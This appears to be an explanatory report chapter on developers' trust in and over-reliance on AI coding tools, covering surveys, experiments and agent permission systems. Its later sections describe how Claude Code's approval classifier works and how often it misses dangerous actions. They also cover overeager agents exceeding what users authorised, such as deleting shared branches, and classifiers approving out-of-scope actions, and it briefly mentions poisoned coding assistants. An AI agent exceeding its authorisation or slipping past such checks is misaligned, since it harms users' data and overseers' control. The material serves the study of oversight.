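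Stack Overflow added up the first four answers and reported that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 31% matches neither published figure for 2025. More importantly, a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that they trust it when they can easily verify the output, and be counted in the 87%.

The new answers probably account for most of the jump. Stack Overflow attributes it to developers finding better ways to use the tools. That may be part of it, but developers' general opinion of AI tools hardly changed. The share with a favourable view rose from 60% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view from 20% to 22%.

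Whether the 48% trust AI at all depends on what they mean by verifying. A developer who checks everything thoroughly before using it takes little risk, while one who glances at the output takes more. Excluding the 48%, the total who trust AI falls to 39%. Excluding the low-risk answer as well, it falls to 23%. Only 7% trust AI for important decisions.

The sample may also have changed between years. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and email list. In 2025, trust ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India, so a different mix of countries could change the overall percentage even if no one's opinion changed.

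### "Fully trust" and "trust"

Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025. Most were software engineers, and all had used AI at work in the past year. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), the statement they responded to was "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Only 4% completely agreed, and Sonar reported that the other 96%, including everyone who somewhat agreed, "don't fully trust" the code. BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* dropped the word "fully" and reported that 96% "do not trust" it. The headline of TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* dropped the word too.

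The Sonar and Stack Overflow results look incompatible, but the answers behind them are very similar.

| Survey | Strongest trust answer | Any trust | Any distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 3% | 33% | 46% |
| Sonar, October 2025 | 4% | 29% | 48% |

The last two Sonar figures depend on its chart listing answers and percentages in the same order. Sonar's way of counting would put 97% of Stack Overflow's respondents among those who did not fully trust AI, and Stack Overflow's way would put almost a third of Sonar's respondents among those who trusted it.

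Sonar counted agreement more loosely for another statement, that AI code often "looks correct but isn't reliable". It reported 61% agreement, which includes people who only somewhat agreed. Fewer than one in five completely agreed. Both choices make the results look worse for AI code, which suits a company that sells software for checking code. The report also has a chapter presenting Sonar's own product as "the essential verification layer for AI code".

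Sonar's commercial interest affects the headlines more than the underlying answers, since the Solidity programming language community's survey of 1,095 developers also found 45% expressing distrust. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest too, because it licenses its archive of human answers to AI companies as a way to improve trust. Its chief executive used the 2025 results to promote the company as a "trusted human intelligence layer".

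Wording the question differently would change the headline result. In its *Survey Questions*, DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, asks how much people trusted "the quality of the output from AI-generated code" over the last three months. The answers range from "not at all" to "a great deal", so respondents can report several degrees of trust but not active distrust.

Sonar's other well-known figure is that only 48% of developers always check AI code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). This is the share who completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27% apparently somewhat agreed, so they presumably check most of the time. Some of the rest may check later, since committed code must often still pass automated tests and a colleague's review. Sonar presents the 48% as surprisingly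 low next to the 96%, but it did not report whether the developers who distrust the code are the ones who check it.

None of these surveys compared people's answers with how often the code was right, so 33% could be too much trust or too little. The answers about checking are also self-reported. A developer who skims the account-deletion job for ten seconds and one who runs it on a hundred made-up accounts could both completely agree that they always check.

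## Measuring trust by what developers do

A code editor can log every suggestion a developer accepts or dismisses, so researchers don't have to rely on developers' own accounts. They usually summarize these logs with the acceptance rate, the percentage of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in daily work, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025).

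An acceptance rate reflects habit as well as trust. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, compared accepted and rejected suggestions in a large set of industrial data. Developers who had accepted many suggestions in the past accepted more than others did. So did people with older versions of the editor, which is hard to connect with the quality of the code. The rate also doesn't measure whether the accepted code was good.

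### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

If researchers know which outputs were right, they can count two kinds of mistake separately:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and two developers each accept 80 of them.

| | First developer | Second developer |
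|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |

The second developer accepts 80% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones, which is no better than accepting 80% of all suggestions at random. The second developer's program ends up with four times as much wrong code as the first's, even though both developers have the same acceptance rate.

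Signal detection theory measures separately how well a developer can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones and how readily they accept suggestions in general. It assumes that each suggestion gives the developer an impression of its quality, that correct suggestions look better on average, and that the developer accepts any suggestion that looks better than some threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect suggestions make. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold, and is negative for a developer who leans towards accepting.

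d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the first developer, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 2.49 and c is −0.40. For the second developer, both shares are 0.80, so d′ is 0 and c is −0.84.

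A banner meant to reduce over-reliance by warning that AI makes mistakes might make developers stricter without helping them see which code is wrong. If the first developer moved to a neutral threshold (c = 0) with the same sensitivity, they would accept about 71 right suggestions and 2 wrong ones. That would halve the number of wrong suggestions accepted but also reject about five more right ones. The second developer gains much less from caution and needs a better way of checking. Rejecting half of all suggestions at random would still let in 10 wrong ones and lose 40 right ones.

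The best threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a correct suggestion saves 20 minutes and a wrong one takes ten hours to repair, accepting saves time on average only when the chance that the code is right exceeds 600/(600 + 20), or about 97%. The threshold should be higher still for the account-deletion job, where a mistake could destroy customers' pictures. A developer who rejects some correct code there may be acting sensibly, although the formula counts those rejections as under-reliance.

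Researchers rarely have all four numbers, because developers usually discard rejected code and nobody checks whether it would have worked. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, does cite evidence that developers sometimes reject correct code because it is complex or comes without an explanation. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a common shortcut is to make the tool more or less trustworthy and measure whether people's reliance changes to match, which puts Jacovi's thought experiment about warranted trust into practice.

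### Accepting first and checking later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do before and after they accept a suggestion. They gave 21 programmers at a large organisation about 20 minutes for a coding task with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled each segment with one of twelve activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion.

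Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent 22.4% of the average session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Much of the checking would not show up in logs, because programmers often accepted a suggestion in order to look at it properly. Some wanted to see it in the editor's usual colours instead of grey, and others wanted to see where the next few lines would lead. The programmers reported putting off thinking about a suggestion in this way 61 times. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Counting the later checks raised the average time spent verifying a suggestion accepted this way from about 3 seconds to 15.

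The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall, with individual rates from 14% to 61%. Because they accepted some suggestions only to take a closer look, Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. That is a better measure of reliance, but it also counts wrong code that nobody has noticed. The researchers did not assess whether accepted suggestions were correct, so the study gives no over-reliance rate. It also had no group working without Copilot, so the 22.4% cannot be read as a net loss of time, and the 17 programmers who said that Copilot had made them faster may have been right.

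### Insecure code and confident programmers

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) judged the finished code themselves. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, they gave 47 people, mostly students, a series of security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one, and everyone could search the web. The assistant was based on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current agent.

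| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results were mixed on a fifth task, in C. The assistant's code for the folder task often checked that a file's path began with the permitted folder's name, but not whether the rest of the path led back out. This code worked in an ordinary test but allowed an attacker to reach files outside the folder.

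The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Some direct comparisons between the groups were significant, such as the one for signing (p = 0.039). But after Perry and colleagues controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the difference across all tasks was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and no single task's difference was significant after they corrected for running several tests.

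On every task, the participants with AI were also more confident on average that their answers were secure. Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to have less secure code. On the folder task, those with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, though only about four people had secure answers. Trust may have led people to skip checks, or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant and missed its mistakes.

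Perry and colleagues also used copying as a proxy for trust. On the database task, participants with no security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 7% for participants who had some. Nobody copied any output on the C task, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages. One participant, unsure about a detail of an encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

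The tools have improved a great deal since then, but a more recent study still found a gap between working code and secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks, but gave limited help in making it secure. Many developers did not realise that their final code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them that security would be evaluated.

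Judging finished code takes a lot of work, and experts disagree about it. Two members of Perry's team examined every answer, and a third joined them to settle disagreements by majority vote. Their initial agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team had to drop a sixth task, about displaying a user's text in a browser, because the instruction was so vague that many participants avoided the security problem. The account-deletion task, which doesn't define "inactive", would be just as hard to grade.

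### Errors that researchers plant

Researchers can avoid much of the grading by planting the errors themselves. An early example is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), a laboratory study of poisoning, in which attackers use malicious training data to make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. Developers who generated code with a poisoned tool were more likely to produce vulnerable programs, regardless of their security expertise.

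*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some revisions were wrong. Singh and colleagues varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. Complexity may have made errors harder to see, which would lower sensitivity, or it may have made developers give up and accept more revisions of both kinds, which would change bias. The share of correct revisions accepted at each level of complexity would help to distinguish these explanations.

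It is surprising that the label had no effect, given how many developers say they distrust AI's output. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 28 students, who did more of some kinds of checking and performed better when told that code came from a language model. That study measured how people inspected and repaired code, while Singh's measured a single decision, so both results may be right.

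Comments can also affect how much AI-written code programmers adopt, even though comments do not change what the code does. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI solutions to a programming problem, with or without AI-written comments, and measured how closely their submitted answers resembled the solutions. The comments affected adoption regardless of the programmers' expertise. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that in experiments on other kinds of AI advice, explanations could raise reliance whether or not the AI was right.

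Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted errors on the largest scale. In 2025, 917 students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland described small programming tasks to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the system had the same model add a realistic bug and showed the student a version that ran but failed the tests. One bug counted every negative number twice, and another started a loop one position too far along.

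When the first code they saw contained a planted bug, 68% of students began by editing it, 31% sent a new instruction, and about 1% did neither. Of those who edited, 92% got the program working before they went back to the model. But these results are weak evidence about over-reliance, because the students did not have to discover the bug on their own. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and running the code showed them which tests had failed. The experiment measured how well beginners repair a small bug once they know it is there, but not how many of them would have found it by reading the code.

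Planting bugs creates other problems. The Auckland bugs were mostly changes to a single line, and someone who can spot a wrong loop may still miss that an agent has misunderstood the whole task. More than 90% of the model's replies in the Auckland study contained a planted bug or one of the model's own, and a student who expects a bug every time reads code differently from a developer whose agent is usually right. A more realistic error rate would require developers to judge many more outputs. If an agent were wrong 2% of the time, a developer would have to judge 1,000 outputs to see the 20 wrong ones in the worked example.

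### Deadlines and consequences

How much people check code also depends on how much time they have. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task. Experiments outside programming have found that people rely on AI more when its answers are hard to check. A high over-reliance rate in a timed experiment may therefore reflect time pressure as much as trust. Perry's participants had two hours for all their tasks.

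The participants also had little to lose, since they received a $30 gift card whatever they wrote and their encryption code would not be used to protect real messages. People might check more carefully if a mistake could harm a customer or their own reputation. On the other hand, the participants knew that the tasks were about security and that they were being recorded, which may have made them more careful than usual.

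Surveys suggest that developers also accept wrong code in everyday work. Of 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53). The survey did not measure how much wrong code respondents caught, so one may have missed one bug in a thousand while another missed half.

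### Believing in a speedup that did not happen

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that year by METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, but they could still work without AI if they thought it would not help.

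The researchers compared the average completion times, adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the cut had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

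The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (their predictions correlated with the real times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. But they misjudged whether the tool was worth using at all, which an acceptance rate or a count of bugs would not have revealed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have been happy to accept part of the extra time in exchange.

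Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from developers who knew their projects so well, and other trials had different results. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google, which estimated that AI features cut the time 96 engineers spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that freelance developers in an earlier trial of Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster, but estimated their productivity gain at about 35%. Developers can therefore underestimate AI's help as well as overestimate it.

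METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and by more than it estimated, but it calls the data unreliable.

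Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the study harder to run. Some refused to take part, although METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed some of the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. This reluctance is strong evidence of reliance on AI, but it leaves researchers with less and less data on work done without AI for comparison.

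Self-reports have become much more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey did not time anyone's work, so nobody knows how far off the typical answer was.

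Coding agents make all these measurements harder. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Shah and colleagues point out that acceptance is already harder to calculate for chat than for code completion, where developers clearly accept or reject each suggestion. An agent may change twenty files in one run, and the developer may keep most of them, rewrite two and never open the rest. The clearest remaining yes-or-no decisions are about the agent's actions, and researchers have begun to plant dangerous commands among those too.

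## Approving an agent's actions one by one

Before the photo company's agent can test the account-deletion job, the permission prompt shows the developer the command and offers choices such as allowing it once, allowing similar commands from now on, or refusing.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes when Claude Code asks developers for approval. In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. Developers can write rules that always allow, always ask about or always refuse particular commands. They can also choose a mode that approves file edits automatically, or one called "bypass permissions" that approves almost everything. Anthropic recommends using "bypass permissions" only inside a container or virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the rest of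 the computer.

The developer has to predict a command's effect from a line or two of text. For example, a command that runs a deletion job looks the same whether the settings file points to a test database or the live one.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Most approval prompts concern harmless commands, so reading them carefully rarely catches a dangerous one. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and a developer needed 20 seconds to understand each command, they would spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command they found.

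Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning as it repeats, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Approval prompts often reach developers in the middle of other work. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also justify replacing most of the prompts in the code editor Cursor by saying that people stop reading carefully after enough of them.

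Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and developers usually have an opinion about that. Plans probably also deserve rejection more often than single commands do, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates overstates how much more attention users pay to plans.

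Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so it can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared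 the testers' answers with those of its approval classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place in Claude Code's auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
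| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' over-reliance was therefore 86%. If each tester had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failures. Anthropic also does not say how it chose when to show the planted prompt. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been those who click through prompts fastest.

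Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their judgement cannot be fully measured. If they refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for the careful developer in the earlier worked example.

### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic published these results a week before it began making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in the change. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The planted commands may also have been easy to catch, since the classifier has a long list of forbidden actions and should detect clearly dangerous ones most easily.

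Like the participants in Perry's experiment, the testers had little to lose, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. A developer at the photo company would probably recognise the address of the live customer database, and would have to explain to customers what happened to their pictures. A paid tester in an unfamiliar environment does not know what is valuable there. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing or minding, but a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a threat to their own data.

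Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

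Percentages of flagged sessions can mislead. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

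### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often, in their own projects, they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they did so often. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. These figures are self-reported.

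Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Approving a familiar or low-risk action at a glance can be sensible, so Wu and colleagues treat these answers as reports of a habit, not of mistakes. They did not ask which commands developers had allowed in advance.

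Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

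Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. A permission prompt that showed which files a command would change might help for the same reason, but the survey could not test this.

The developers also rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Ratings of 4 or 5 were most common for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least common for planning (34%) and security and compliance (39%). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

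Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Developers may therefore review permission prompts least closely when their agents have the most freedom. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

### How an approval classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version the company released as a preview in March 2026. Each action goes through up to four steps, ending at the first one that determines whether the action is allowed.

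1. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with narrow commands that the user has allowed in advance. It ignores broad rules, such as one allowing every Python program, because these would let the most dangerous commands skip the later steps.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, since the developer can review them in the repository's history.
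3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. A model answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning first and under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter answers yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This removes most of the false alarms.

In the deletion task, the agent could open the file that describes the accounts table at the first step and write the job at the second. The agent's request to run the job would go to the filter.

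The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. Removing this text protects the classifier but also hides facts that a developer might know. For example, if the live database's address is in an existing settings file, the classifier receives the command that runs the job but not the address.

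A block does not usually interrupt the developer, because the agent receives a notice and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions from its employees' sessions. Some of these actions were overeager, meaning the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" might delete copies of the code on a shared server when the user meant only those on their own machine.

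| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could interpret "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

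Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. Anthropic intended it mainly for people who would otherwise bypass permissions. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

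Between March and August, Anthropic went from comparing the classifier with a careful reviewer to comparing it with an average user who clicks through prompts. The classifier can be worse than the reviewer but better than that user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the first run of the deletion job.

Cursor's classifier is also the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The classifier therefore rarely interrupts people, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through.

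### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to cancel old computing jobs, and some of the matching jobs belong to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of those it let through were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, but the classifier also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues point out that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

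Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same requests to three agents. Their classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark's answer key permitted. Stronger models did not reliably do better. The main cause was that the requests left out the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key permits deleting only that user's own, but the request does not say so. The instruction to delete "inactive" accounts also leaves the limit unstated.

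Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved: limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
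| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the classifiers had become better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, not just stricter. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the classifiers didn't apply the stated rule. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 16 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway, nearly always giving a reason such as the damage being small or reversible. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so they were more complete than those a busy developer would write.

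These results show that a developer who leaves a limit unstated may still know what they meant, but the classifier has no way to find out. The experiment with paid testers could not show this because the projects were not their own. Asking the developer once, before the run, what "inactive" means would make better use of their knowledge than fifty prompts about commands. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

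### Fixed limits instead of judgement

Some critics prefer fixed restrictions to case-by-case judgement by a person or an AI. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software blogger Willison (2026) distrusts AI-based protections against hostile instructions because they are non-deterministic and may allow an action one time but block it the next. Willison wants agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. If the sandbox has no route to the live database, the agent cannot delete customers' accounts, however a model classifies the command.

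A classifier makes dangerous commands less likely to run, but it can still miss some. At the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, and if misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten dangerous commands would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) accepted that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people. But Willison also pointed to the 11% miss rate, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

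InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that classifiers and training can influence an agent's behaviour but cannot guarantee it, so limits on files, networks and running programs have to set the hard boundary. Such limits also leave people with fewer actions to approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

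The objections to relying on a sandbox alone are mostly practical. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The deletion job, for example, must eventually reach the real accounts. Fixed limits can also be too coarse. InfoQ notes that permission to contact a website lets an agent do anything it can through that site.

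Fixed permission rules have a similar weakness. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in their instructions to Claude Code with the tool's built-in permission rules. An automated count found that the permission rules could enforce 16.6% of the developers' rules, and human labelling suggested that the true share was lower. For example, permission rules cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because they do not check what a file contains.

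Developers can combine fixed limits with a classifier, as OpenAI does in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works inside a sandbox and a separate agent that reviews its requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Auto-review changes only the reviewer and leaves those limits the same, so a wrong approval can do damage only where the agent has asked to cross them.

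*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running a command where the system can undo it, then approving or rejecting it based on its effects. For example, a reviewer would see that a job had deleted rows from the customer database, even if the command's text did not show this. This works only for effects that the system can contain and reverse, so it would not help with an email that the job had already sent to customers.

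Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, 35% a clearer view of what the agent does and why, 34% firmer limits on what it may do, and 19% ways to contain or undo its mistakes.

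## How supervision changes when agents work longer between checks

A developer who stops approving actions one at a time has to catch mistakes while the agent is running or after it has finished, and a longer run may contain more of them.

### How errors add up over a run

Suppose each step has the same small chance, p, of an error that neither the agent nor anyone else catches, and that an error in one step makes no difference to the others. Then, for a run of n steps,

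chance of a clean run = (1 − p)^n

| Steps in the run | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' logs, found an average of 11 tool calls per request. A request of that length nearly always finishes without an error at either error rate, but at 0.1% per step, most runs of 1,000 steps contain at least one error.

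Real runs differ from this formula, partly because agents correct some of their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and fixes nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of steps still contain an error. If it fixes 99 out of 100, only 0.01% do, and the chance that a 1,000-step run ends with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 90%.

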